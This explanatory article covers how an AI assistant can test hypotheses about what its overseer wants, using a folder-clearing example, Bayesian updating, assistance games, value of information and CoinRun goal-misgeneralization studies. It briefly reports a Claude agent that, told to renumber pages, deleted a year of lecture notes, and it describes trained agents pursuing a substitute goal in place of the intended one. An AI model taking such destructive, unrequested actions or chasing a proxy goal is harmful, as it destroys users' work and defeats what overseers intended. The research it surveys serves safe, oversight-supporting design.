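# How an AI can safely test what its overseers want

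## What does it mean for an AI to test its hypotheses about what people want?

An AI system working for people has to infer what they want from incomplete evidence, such as an instruction, a reward signal or a few examples of good work. This evidence usually fits more than one hypothesis. To find out which is right, the system can ask a question, show the person a proposal, or take a small step and watch the reaction. Researchers treat this as a problem of experimenting under uncertainty. It is complicated because how much harm an experiment does depends on what people want, which is what the experiment is meant to reveal.

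An office assistant has access to shared files. Its overseer (the person or people whose wishes it should serve, and who can answer or correct it) types "clear the old project folder" and goes into a meeting. The instruction has at least three sensible readings, each of which is an intent hypothesis, a possible account of what the overseer wants. The overseer may want everything deleted (D), everything archived (A), or only the duplicates removed (P). Based on the wording and earlier requests, the assistant gives D a probability of 0.6, A 0.3 and P 0.1. These probabilities make up its belief, which is called the prior before new evidence arrives and the posterior afterwards.

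The table shows the score for each of three possible actions under each hypothesis. The last column shows the sum of each action's scores, each weighted by the probability of its hypothesis.

| Action | If D is right (0.6) | If A is right (0.3) | If P is right (0.1) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete all | 10 | −100 | −100 | −34 |
| Archive all | 4 | 10 | 2 | 5.6 |
| Remove duplicates | 2 | 3 | 10 | 3.1 |

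For "delete all" the sum is 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.1 × (−100) = −34, so the action that suits the most likely hypothesis is by far the worst of the three. An assistant that acted only on that hypothesis would delete the folder and be right six times in ten, but the other four times the files would be gone. Assuming there is no backup, deletion is irreversible, meaning that nobody can practically undo its effects, whereas an overseer who wanted deletion and got an archive has only lost some disk space. If A and P keep their three-to-one ratio, the probability of D has to pass about 0.95 before deletion has a higher expected value than archiving.

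Archiving is the assistant's best option when it doesn't know which hypothesis is right, but it scores only 5.6. If the assistant knew, it could score 10 every time, so finding out is worth some effort.

Losses as large as the −100 in the table do occur. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported in *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* that a Claude agent assigned to number pages had also deleted a year of lecture notes. The agent attributed this to carelessness, so the case is a better example of a large loss than of an ambiguous instruction.

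### What one answer teaches

Each column of scores is a reward function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, higher for what the overseer wants more. A policy, such as "archive unless the overseer confirms deletion", is a rule for choosing an action in every situation the AI might face, including situations that differ only in what it has learned so far. Once the intent hypotheses are written as reward functions, the assistant can compare policies by averaging, as above, and can treat anything the overseer does as evidence about the scores.

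Bayes' rule turns that evidence into a new belief. For a hypothesis h and an answer from the overseer:

P(h | answer) = P(answer | h) × P(h) / P(answer)

The assistant multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the chance that an overseer with those wishes would have given this answer, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. It already has the prior, but it still needs P(answer | h), a model of how people answer.

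The usual choice is the Boltzmann model, in which people tend to pick the better option and do so more reliably when the difference is large. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, set it out in a general form. If r(c) is the reward of option c under hypothesis h, then:

P(c | h) = exp(β × r(c)) / sum of exp(β × r(c′)) over all the options c′

The coefficient β stands for how rational the person is. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains that the person chooses at random when β is zero and always picks the best option as β grows towards infinity. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), statisticians call the same formula the multinomial logit model, or the Bradley-Terry model when there are only two options. Jeon and colleagues also derive the formula by modelling a person who settles for an option that is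 good enough on average, with β falling as the person allows more slack.

Suppose β = 0.5 and the assistant asks, "Should I delete everything or archive everything?", and the overseer replies "archive". An overseer who wants deletion sees a difference of six points between the options and would still answer "archive" about 5% of the time. Overseers of the other two kinds see a difference of more than a hundred points and would practically always answer "archive".

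| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of the answer "archive" | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.6 | 0.047 | 0.028 | 0.07 |
| A | 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.300 | 0.70 |
| P | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.100 | 0.23 |

The one-word answer changes D from the most likely hypothesis to an unlikely one, and raises the expected value of archiving from 5.6 to 7.7. The size of the shift depends on β. With β = 0.1, the assistant would attribute more of the answer to noise, and the probability of D would fall only to 0.35.

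The opposite reply, "delete", is more troubling. The model with β = 0.5 gives an overseer who wanted an archive about a one in 10²⁴ chance of saying this, so the assistant becomes certain of D. Real people misread questions and tap the wrong button far more often than that. If the chance of such a slip is 10%, the posterior for D is about 0.93, just under the threshold of 0.95, so archiving is still the better action. An assistant that relied on the formula alone would delete the folder.

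*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types* (2022) reports, from experiments and theory, that overestimating a person's rationality (setting β too high) is particularly harmful when inferring rewards, and that estimating β from the person's behaviour helps avoid this error. It also reports that a noisy-choice model with a learned β can approximate many known human biases.

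That last result has limits, because some mistakes do not behave like noise. A near-even split of answers can mean that people hardly care which option they get, or that they did not look closely, and a Bradley-Terry fit treats both as a small difference in reward. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) constructs cases in which the majority is right on every pair but the fitted rewards still rank the options wrongly. This can happen because a single set of rewards can reproduce the answers only if the log odds that people prefer the first option to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first sum to zero, and the same holds for every other such loop. To account for limited attention, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, give each feature of a task its own β, which drops to zero for a feature that the person ignores. In the folder example,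 an overseer may think about disk space when answering but not about the colleagues who still use the files.

### A shared goal that only one side knows

Bayes' rule specifies what the assistant should believe. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models why the assistant should find out what the overseer wants and why the overseer should help. The model belongs to a family now known as assistance games, in which a person and an AI act in the same world and receive the same reward. The person knows the reward function, but the AI knows only a prior over possible reward functions and has to learn the rest from what the person does. In the folder example, the hidden part of the reward function takes one of three values: D, A or P.

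In this set-up, the AI needs no separate bonus for curiosity, because a better idea of the reward function earns it more reward. The person also has a reason to teach the AI, even if teaching requires some sacrifice.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the second point with office supplies. A person makes two items, which can be paperclips, staples or one of each, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Working alone, the person would make two paperclips, for a reward of 1.04. A robot that interprets this as self-interested behaviour, and that began with every valuation equally likely, concludes that paperclips are much more valuable than staples and makes 90 of them, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each instead, they give up 0.04 in reward, but the robot infers that the two are about equally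 valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. People may well act differently when they know that an AI is learning from them, and an AI that doesn't account for this will misinterpret what they do.

The same work proves that at least one optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state of the world and the AI's belief. The AI can therefore forget how it got its evidence, as long as it has updated its probabilities correctly.

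Keeping an AI's estimates of what people want accurate is hard outside small examples. Early studies worked with about ten possible reward functions or fewer, according to *AssistanceZero* (2025), which moved to an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies assistance games with many rounds, in which each action by the person both earns reward and serves as a signal to the AI. Its algorithms approach about 63% of the reward of the best pair of policies, and it proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share, given a standard assumption about computational complexity. On the podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell described assistance games as primarily an analytical tool, and doubted that the inference methods of the time could track uncertainty well enough for highly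 capable systems.

Researchers have nonetheless applied the framework to language models. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes out candidate intents as sentences and weights each by how well it fits the conversation. This is a rough form of Bayes' rule, and nobody has to list every possible intent in advance.

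### Asking, showing and acting

The assistant has three ways to get evidence out of its overseer, and each can go wrong in its own manner.

An AI can query its overseer by asking a question in words, which damages no files but takes time and patience. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues count the effort of reading a question and writing the answer as a burden on the user. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) points out that an AI may have too many uncertain actions, or need to take them too fast, for a person to check each one. A question can also mislead the assistant if it leaves out the option the overseer wants. An overseer who wants only the duplicates gone, but has to choose between deleting and archiving, will say "archive". The assistant then assigns A a probability of 0.70 when P is true.

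The AI can show imagined outcomes. The assistant might display how the folder would look under two plans and ask which is better. This is still a query, but about a hypothetical behaviour, and people often recognise what they want more easily than they can describe it. The danger is that the preview may leave out an important consequence. If it lists file names and sizes, the overseer may approve a deletion without learning that another team's report draws on two of the spreadsheets. The AI can partly address this by directing the overseer's attention. In a user study by Merker and colleagues, robots that told people which features to focus on when comparing two motions learned their preferences better. However, the AI can't draw attention to a consequence it failed to predict.

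An AI can also take a test action, which is a real action taken partly to learn from the overseer's reaction, such as moving one stale file to the archive. Jeon and colleagues show how to interpret such reactions with the same formula as spoken answers. The formula requires the set of things the person could have done and the robot behaviour that each corresponds to. When someone switches a robot off, the alternative was to let it carry on, so the robot can infer that stopping was better than whatever it was about to do. The method's weakness is that the AI has to guess the set of alternatives. If the overseer says nothing after the file moves, their silence is evidence of approval only if they noticed. Any harm from a test action is also real and immediate, whatever the AI learns from it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that asking first often brings no benefit where users can easily correct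 an action, but nobody can easily correct the deletion of the folder.

### Three fields that each solve part of the problem

Experimental design is the branch of statistics that deals with choosing a measurement before taking it. *Bayesian experimental design without posterior calculations* (2019) describes how this typically involves weighing how informative a measurement is against its cost. *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* traces the idea of ranking experiments by their expected information to Dennis Lindley in 1956. This tradition offers two measures of a good test, which are information gain, the expected fall in uncertainty, and value of information, the expected improvement in the next decision. Information alone is a poor guide to how an assistant should act, because deleting the folder in front of the overseer would be a highly informative experiment. To rule it out, the assistant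 has to weigh the consequences of the deletion, whose value could be −10, +100 or something else depending on what the overseer wants.

 A negative cost is a gain: under D the overseer is pleased to see the files go.

Active preference learning applies the same logic to people's judgements. The AI chooses which behaviours to ask people to compare, so that it can learn the reward function from a few comparisons. Merker and colleagues, for instance, have a robot pick the pair of motions whose comparison should be most informative. This method requires little effort from people, but it relies on the model of how they answer and doesn't specify which real actions the AI may take while it is still unsure.

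Safe exploration is the study of how an AI can learn from real actions by trial and error without disaster. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) states the strict requirement that every policy the AI tries while learning, including the final one, must be safe. Amodei and colleagues give an everyday example. Someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and needs little prior knowledge to see that the book is safer.

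Most of this work, though, starts from a settled definition of harm. Amodei and colleagues treat safe exploration as a problem that remains after the designer has specified the right objective. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* assumes that the AI knows the constraint it must respect but not how its environment behaves. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) lets the safety function be unknown, provided the AI can estimate it from measurements and begins in states known to be safe. Some such condition seems unavoidable. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) conclude that to discover which actions are catastrophic without trying them, an agent needs an extra assumption, such as advance knowledge of the constraint, a safe fallback or someone to ask.

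In the folder example, the assistant doesn't know what counts as harm. Deleting everything is a success under D and a disaster under A. No sensor can measure whether the overseer still needs a file, so the evidence has to come from the overseer. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) takes a step in this direction by learning from people's preferences both what counts as harm and how much of it is acceptable. In the meantime, the assistant can keep to actions that are tolerable under every hypothesis it holds, such as archiving, whose lowest score in the table is 2. But this only protects against harms that those hypotheses cover. If a court has ordered the company to leave the folder untouched, archiving is harmful too, and none of D, A and P accounts for the order.

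## Where do the rival hypotheses come from, and what if the right one is missing?

The folder example started with the hypotheses D, A and P already written down. A real assistant has to come up with them itself, and it can't test a hypothesis it never formed. If it considers only deletion, it has no rival hypothesis to ask about.

Many different rules often fit the same training examples, but a standard learning algorithm returns only one and doesn't indicate that there were others. Lee, Yao and Finn explain in *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) that it tends to pick the rule that relies on the most salient features. They cite a set of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a thin drain in place to treat it. A classifier can learn to look for the drain and then do badly on untreated patients, the ones who need the diagnosis. Training several classifiers separately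 doesn't solve this, because they all tend to learn the same simple rule.

### The tank fable

In an old story, which Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* calls a fable, a neural network seemed to learn to find enemy tanks in photographs of a forest. All the photographs with tanks were taken on sunny days and all those without on cloudy days, so the network had actually learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, repeats another version, in which the network separates Soviet tanks from American ones. It also describes a less famous case from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, whose laboratory had a classifier that identified types of bug on microscope slides remarkably well. The laboratory had made the slides for different types on different days, and the classifier was telling them apart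 by the size of the bubbles in the slides.

A person looking at the tank photographs might have asked whether the labels were about tanks, weather or brightness. The network lacks what Arbital calls the ability to notice ambiguous inductions. Taylor and colleagues want systems that detect this kind of ambiguity and query the user only when necessary.

Asking questions is not enough if they all come from the same wrong idea, because correct answers can simply make that idea more precise. In an example from Arbital, a system learning to recognize pictures of tanks has mistaken brightness for the concept. To find the cutoff, it shows the user random fields of pixels at medium brightness. The user, who doesn't know what these are for, correctly answers "not tanks", and the system concludes that a picture of a tank has to be very bright.

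One remedy Arbital lists is to block the concept the system has already learned, retrain the system on the same examples, and see whether it can learn a substantially different concept.

### Generating alternatives and choosing between them

Stuart Armstrong, a co-founder of Aligned AI, calls the wider problem concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept to situations where the features that used to define it no longer occur together. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he describes an AI that is rewarded for pictures of happy people. In its training data, every picture of a smiling face has the word "happy" written on it. When the AI later becomes able to change the text, it starts to matter whether the reward was for the smile or the word. Armstrong wants the AI to respond with a candidate reward function for each.

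There may be far more than two candidate hypotheses. Armstrong's example is a set of images that show either a zero above a zero or a one above a one. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve of every digit would distinguish the images equally well. Unlabelled images from the new setting can narrow the candidates. If many show a zero above a one, the useful distinction is between top and bottom. Even so, Armstrong says that choosing just two candidates is a human judgement about which features are important.

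An AI can sometimes satisfy several of its candidate hypotheses at once. Armstrong (2020), in *If I were a well-intentioned AI... II*, considers an agent that has learned to reach a red door, which was the only red object in its training mazes. In a new maze the door is blue and a window is red. The goal could be to reach a door or to reach a red object, so the agent should visit both. If the episode then continues, the agent faces another ambiguity, because training always stopped at the door and it can't tell whether it was rewarded for arriving or for being there. After both visits, only the "being there" hypotheses affect what it should do next, so it maximises expected reward by standing for ever beside the door or the window, whichever is more likely to be the goal. If the agent can ask which is right, Armstrong would have it accept some loss to do so.

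Lee and colleagues turned the two steps into a working method for classifiers. Their example is a set of pictures in which all the cows stand on grass and all the camels on sand. They train one network with several outputs, called heads, each of which is a separate classifier. The training minimises a sum of two main parts:

loss = errors of each head on the labelled pictures + λ × mutual information between each pair of heads on unlabelled pictures

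Mutual information measures how much you can learn about one head's prediction from another's, and λ sets its weight. Making the predictions independent pushes one head towards the animal and another towards the background. Simply rewarding heads for disagreeing would not work, since a head that always gave the opposite answer to its neighbour would be using the same feature. The method then finds the unlabelled pictures on which the heads differ most, such as a cow in a desert, and a person labels a few of them, though in some experiments one label was enough.

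Lee and colleagues tested this on photographs of birds. In the labelled set, every waterbird had water behind it and every landbird had land. Their method's accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for two networks trained separately. Using the same kind of question to choose between the two separate networks raised accuracy only to 36.0%, because those networks were too similar for the question to help much.

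The method does need unlabelled pictures from the new setting. If no cow has ever appeared on sand, nothing pushes the heads apart.

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent starts on the left and must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. "Go right" and "get the coin" were both consistent with every reward the agents received. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agents generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

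Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents learn such a substitute goal because it uses simpler features or brings reward more often than the intended one. It is hard to predict which substitute an agent will learn. When they trained another agent to find a yellow line in a maze and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) reports the opposite tendency across more than 100 training sequences in mazes, with shape usually mattering more than colour. Goals learned early in training also persisted after a later stage had rewarded something else.

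Designers who control the training can fix the problem there. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced it by placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original failure and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could handle coins in any position. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) doesn't require the designer to know in advance which levels distinguish the goals, but it assumes that the reward is correct in those levels. An assistant given an ambiguous instruction has no such reward to learn from.

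In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried the harder version, in which the agent gets no reward information in the new levels. Their Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE) first learns from levels with the coin on the right. It then explores 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, keeps the images from the first 50 time steps, and compares them with the earlier situations that did and didn't earn reward. It uses this comparison to produce two candidate reward functions, which turned out to correspond to going right and getting the coin.

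The agent can then follow a prudent policy, which maximises the average of the two rewards. Or it can show a person two pictures, each scoring highly under one of the candidates, and ask which is right. The answer provides one bit of information, and the agent then trains for another 100,000 steps on the reward function the person picked.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Gain over the baseline (percentage points) |
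|---|---|---|
| Baseline that only moves and jumps to the right | 55.50% | – |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| Prudent ACE | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE after the one-bit answer | 71.70% | 16.20 |

The baseline is high because an agent running right often hits the coin by accident. Prudent ACE made about three-fifths of the full gain over this baseline without an answer from anyone. In one level, the standard agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall forever, while ACE went back for the coin.

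One bit was enough only because ACE had already reduced the possibilities to two, one of which was correct. Early readers of the result wondered how ACE could narrow them down without a lot of pre-training or specialist knowledge, and how anyone would know that it had found the intended pair. The published work doesn't settle these questions. Armstrong and colleagues describe ACE as proprietary, and *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it's achieved a major breakthrough* (Kahn, 2023) reported that a patent was pending. No independent replication seems to have appeared since, and later work on CoinRun has used other methods.

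### Hypotheses written in words

A language model can propose the candidate hypotheses as sentences, as in Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' work, so nobody has to supply unlabelled data first.

*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) extends assistance games to goals of this kind. The method keeps a list of possible sets of goals, written as sentences. After each piece of dialogue, a language model proposes new candidates and removes unlikely ones. For example, a user might begin with "buy cake ingredients", then mention that the cake is for twelve people, and later rule out dairy. In one version, the model also compares the remaining candidates in pairs and uses the wins and losses to estimate how plausible each one is. Ma and colleagues don't claim that the method is optimal or that it converges on the right answer.

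The weights that language models give to hypotheses are less dependable than the lists they produce. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) tested models on identifying an animal by asking up to 20 yes-or-no questions. On their own, the models put too much weight on a few animals and often suggested ones that earlier answers had ruled out. The researchers therefore asked for a varied list, checked every candidate against every answer, and gave the remaining candidates equal weight. GPT-4o identified 93% of the animals with this procedure, and 25% with an otherwise identical method that used its unfiltered beliefs.

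Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, also found that questions chosen with equal weights worked better than those chosen with the model's own probabilities. Both sets of experiments used models released in 2024 or earlier, so the gaps may differ in size for current models.

*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) points out that probabilities read off a language model can change when someone rewords the same evidence, though a true posterior would not. *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (2026) describes a model that put almost all its probability on one state because the prompt contained two literal cues for it. A reference calculation that combined all five pieces of evidence with the prior favoured a different state. Correcting the model's output with separate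 calibration data recovered much of the missing probability.

In the folder example, "clear" and "old" are both literal cues for deletion. An overconfident model could easily give D a probability of 0.98, above the 0.95 threshold for deleting. Giving D, A and P a probability of one third each would ignore the evidence in the wording, but it would be safer here because archiving would still have the highest expected value, at 5.3.

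Filtering can also remove the right hypothesis if the overseer taps the wrong button and the assistant rejects every hypothesis that conflicts with that answer. Choudhury and colleagues set a rejection threshold that allows for some error, whereas Kobalczyk and colleagues assume for simplicity that the answers are true.

### When the truth is not on the list

Suppose the overseer has ruled out deletion, leaving A with a probability of 0.75 and P with 0.25. The folder holds 500 files without duplicates. A court order covers 40% of them, and the overseer wants those left alone and the rest archived. None of the assistant's hypotheses matches this. The assistant picks 20 of these files and asks about each one, "Should I archive this?" Allowing for slips, it expects an overseer who wants everything archived to say yes 90% of the time, and one who wants only duplicates removed to say yes 10% of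 the time.

Each yes multiplies the odds of A against P by nine, and each no divides them by nine. The overseer says yes twelve times and no eight times, which multiplies the odds by 9⁴, from 3:1 to 19,683:1. The assistant is now 99.995% sure that the overseer wants everything archived, despite the eight refusals. If it archives the other 480 files, it will move about 190 that the court has ordered the company to leave alone.

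More questions of the same kind would only make the assistant more certain. Bayes' rule compares the hypotheses on the list with each other, but doesn't check whether any of them predicts the answers well. The probability concentrates on the least bad one, which is the hypothesis with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true pattern of answers.

A more cautious design has the same problem. Taylor and colleagues describe "Knows What It Knows" learners, which act only when all their remaining hypotheses agree and otherwise ask a person. These learners make no critical errors and ask only a limited number of questions under certain conditions, one of which is that the set contains a correct hypothesis. D, A and P all imply that spare copies should leave the folder, so such an assistant would remove a duplicate covered by the court order without asking. Researchers have partly relaxed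 this condition, but the number of labels the person has to supply may then grow exponentially with the dimension of the problem, even when the hypotheses are simple linear rules.

Armstrong sets a similar condition for mixing reward functions. The ideal one must be among them and must not start with an unfairly low probability. Even a pessimistic agent judges each action only by the worst case it has considered.

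### Leaving room for what the AI hasn't thought of

One remedy is to add a catch-all hypothesis, "something else", under which yes and no are equally likely. If it has a prior of 5%, and A and P share the rest in the same proportions as before, its probability after the same twenty answers is about 96%. If the overseer had wanted everything archived and had said yes eighteen times, the catch-all's probability would have dropped below one in 20,000.

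The catch-all can give the assistant reason to stop, but it has no column of scores, so the assistant can't use it to work out what to do instead. It also works only if the assistant asks questions whose answers can surprise it. If asked only "delete or archive?", this overseer would say "archive", as A predicts, and the catch-all would become less probable.

The assistant can also check directly whether its best hypothesis fits. If A were right, eight or more refusals in twenty would happen about once in 2,400 times, so a result like that is reason enough to doubt the whole list. It would be better still for the assistant to notice something unusual before it asks or acts. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tried this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. Their agents had trained with the coin on the right, then faced levels with the coin elsewhere,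 where they could ask an expert agent for the next move. Some agents asked when they were unsure what to do, and others asked when an anomaly detector flagged the screen or the agent's internal representation of it.

Help improved the results, but agents that asked when unsure mostly asked too late, at the right-hand wall after they had passed the coin. Asking at random moments worked better and did about as well as using the anomaly detector.

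To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained separate policies on the test levels to decide when to ask. A policy that saw the screen asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. A policy that saw only the agent's internal representation asked more often when the coin was absent. The agent had apparently never learned to represent the coin, so it could not detect that a coin was in the wrong place. An assistant that reads only file names and dates would also miss a court order.

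Open-ended questions can bring in possibilities the AI has left out. In experiments with code, Kobalczyk and colleagues compared asking whether a proposed test case was correct with asking what the program should return for a given input. The second, open-ended question can be more informative, but it takes more effort to answer. For the folder, the assistant might ask, "Is there anything in here I should leave alone?" This works only if the overseer knows about the court order and thinks to mention it.

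If the overseer does mention the court order, the assistant has to score this new hypothesis against the evidence it already has. The order would explain all twenty answers, since the overseer said no to every file it covers and yes to every other file. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an AI can forget how it got its evidence, but their proof assumes that the list of reward functions was complete from the start. An assistant that had kept its probabilities but discarded the answers would have to guess how much weight to give the court order against a rival hypothesis that it already considers 99.995% likely.

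## Which question best separates the hypotheses?

An assistant with a good list of hypotheses can usually think of far more questions than its overseer wants to answer, so it needs a way to score them before asking. The two standard scores are information gain, measured in bits, and value of information, measured in the same units as the rewards. They often give the same ranking, but an assistant that uses only information gain can waste the overseer's time on questions whose answers wouldn't change what it does.

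### Counting uncertainty in bits

The less likely an outcome was, the more surprising it is. If an outcome has probability p, its surprise is −log₂ p bits, which comes to 1 bit for a coin landing heads and 0 for something certain. The average surprise over all the hypotheses h is the entropy of the assistant's belief:

H(h) = −sum over h of P(h) × log₂ P(h)

In the folder example, with D at 0.6, A at 0.3 and P at 0.1, the entropy is 1.295 bits. It would be 1.585 bits if the three were equally likely, and zero if the assistant were sure.

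In 1956 Lindley proposed rating an experiment by how much it should lower this number. Statisticians still call the result Lindley's measure, and Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer (2010), in *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction*, list the design of experiments among its many uses. For a query q with possible answers y, the information gain is:

IG(q) = H(h) − sum over y of P(y | q) × H(h | y)

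Here P(y | q) is the probability the assistant assigns to answer y, and H(h | y) is the entropy that would remain after it updated on that answer with Bayes' rule. The assistant can calculate all of this without asking anything.

Suppose for now that overseers answer truthfully and make no mistakes. If the assistant asks "Should I delete everything, archive everything or remove only the duplicates?", any answer removes all uncertainty, so the gain is the full 1.295 bits. If it asks "Will you need these files again?", an overseer who wants deletion says no and the other two kinds say yes. No uncertainty remains after a no, but a yes, which has a probability of 0.4, leaves A at 0.75 and P at 0.25, an entropy of 0.811 bits. The expected gain is 1.295 − 0.4 × 0.811 = 0.971 bits.

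Swapping the roles of the hypotheses and the answers gives the same quantity in another form:

IG(q) = H(y) − sum over h of P(h) × H(y | h)

H(y) is the assistant's uncertainty about what the overseer will say, and H(y | h) is how much of it would remain if the assistant knew what the overseer wanted. A good question has an answer that is hard for the assistant to predict but easy for the overseer to give. Choudhury and colleagues illustrate the subtraction with a game in which a language model must identify a famous man. The answer to "Is he European?" has an entropy of 0.97 bits, of which 0.17 would remain if the model knew who he was, so the gain is 0.80 bits. Whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal is nearly as hard to predict, at 0.89 bits, but knowing who he was would hardly help. The model would still have 0.88 bits of uncertainty, so the gain is 0.01 bits.

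The second form also makes it easy to allow for slips. For a yes-or-no question, Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, use:

IG(q) = H_b(ε + (1 − 2ε) × p) − H_b(ε)

where p is the probability that the true answer is yes, ε is the chance that the reply comes out wrong, and H_b(x) is the entropy of an event with probability x. With a 10% chance of a slip, "Will you need these files again?" gains only 0.51 bits instead of 0.971.

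### What an answer is worth

Lindley intended the measure for experiments whose purpose is to gain knowledge, not to reach a decision. An assistant with a folder to clear does have a decision to make. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer worked out the corresponding measure for decisions in 1961, and Ronald Howard developed it under the name of information value in 1966. If U(a, h) is the score of action a under hypothesis h, then:

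VOI(q) = sum over y of P(y | q) × [best over a of sum over h of P(h | y) × U(a, h)] − best over a of sum over h of P(h) × U(a, h)

The last term is what the assistant expects if it acts now. In the folder example this is 5.6, from archiving. The rest is what it expects if it hears the answer first and then picks the best action for that answer.

If a question fully reveals the overseer's intent, the assistant always scores 10, so the question is worth 10 − 5.6 = 4.4. If the overseer answers no to "Will you need these files again?", the assistant deletes the files and scores 10. If the overseer answers yes, the best action is to archive them, with an expected score of 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8. The expected score across both answers is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2, so this question is worth 9.2 − 5.6 = 3.6.

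Suppose the assistant also doesn't know whether this overseer prefers summaries as lists or as tables, and considers both equally likely. Asking "Do you want the summary as a list or a table?" would give it a full bit of information about what the overseer wants, but the answer would be useless because the assistant has no summary to write. The table adds two more questions about the folder.

| Question | Information gain (bits) | Value of information |
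|---|---|---|
| Delete everything, archive everything or remove only the duplicates? | 1.295 | 4.4 |
| Do you want the summary as a list or a table? | 1.000 | 0 |
| Will you need these files again? | 0.971 | 3.6 |
| Should I archive everything? | 0.881 | 0 |
| Should I remove only the duplicates? | 0.469 | 0.8 |

The two scores can therefore rank questions differently, even when every question is about the folder. "Should I archive everything?" yields almost twice as many bits as "Should I remove only the duplicates?", but its value is zero because the assistant would archive after either answer. A yes confirms that plan. A no raises D to 0.86, which is still below the 0.95 needed for deletion, so archiving keeps the highest expected score.

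It would be absurd for the AI to archive a folder right after the overseer has said not to. It would be more sensible to ask another question. If that question is "Should I delete everything?", the two questions together are worth the full 4.4, and the calculation gave zero only because it looked just one question ahead.

Mistaken replies make this short-sightedness worse. If the overseer's reply to "Will you need these files again?" is wrong 10% of the time, a no raises D only to 0.93, which is too low to justify deletion. The assistant therefore archives the files whatever the reply, so the question is worth nothing even though it still gains half a bit of information. Its value reaches zero once more than about 7.7% of replies are wrong. Asking twice would be worth about 2.5, because two noes are enough to justify deletion, but an assistant that values one question at a time would never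 ask the first. This calculation assumes that the two mistakes are independent, though, and someone who misunderstood the question once will probably misunderstand it again.

### Why free information never hurts

None of the values in the table is negative, which follows from a theorem I. J. Good published in 1967. By this theorem, the expected utility of deciding after a free observation is never lower than that of deciding now, and it is higher if the observation might change the decision.

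Skyrms gives a short proof in *The Value of Knowledge*, and the folder example illustrates it. Each action's expected score has two parts, one from worlds where the answer is no and one from worlds where it is yes. Without the answer, the assistant has to choose one action for both parts. It archives, which gives 2.4 from the no worlds and 3.2 from the yes worlds, or 5.6 in total. With the answer, it can choose the best action for each part, which gives 6 from deleting after a no and 3.2 from archiving after a yes, or 9.2 in total. Choosing separately can't do worse, because the assistant could always pick the same action twice.

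Skyrms credits earlier versions of the theorem to several people, including Savage and Frank Ramsey, whose version is in two unpublished manuscript pages from the 1920s. The theorem also holds when an observation isn't a definite statement. For example, an overseer's hesitation before answering can shift the assistant's probabilities. According to Skyrms, the result holds as long as the agent regards the coming change in its beliefs as genuine learning, so that its present probabilities equal the average of those it expects to have later.

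The proof needs two assumptions, and an assistant can violate either. One is that the agent is a Bayesian maximiser and knows it, so it expects to update correctly on whatever it finds and then take the action with the highest expected utility. An assistant that misreads or ignores answers may be better off not asking.

The other assumption is that the inquiry doesn't change the situation. Skyrms's example is a film scene in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks that it is dry by lighting it. Deleting the folder to see whether the overseer objects would be the same kind of test. Questions can also break this assumption if they influence what the overseer wants.

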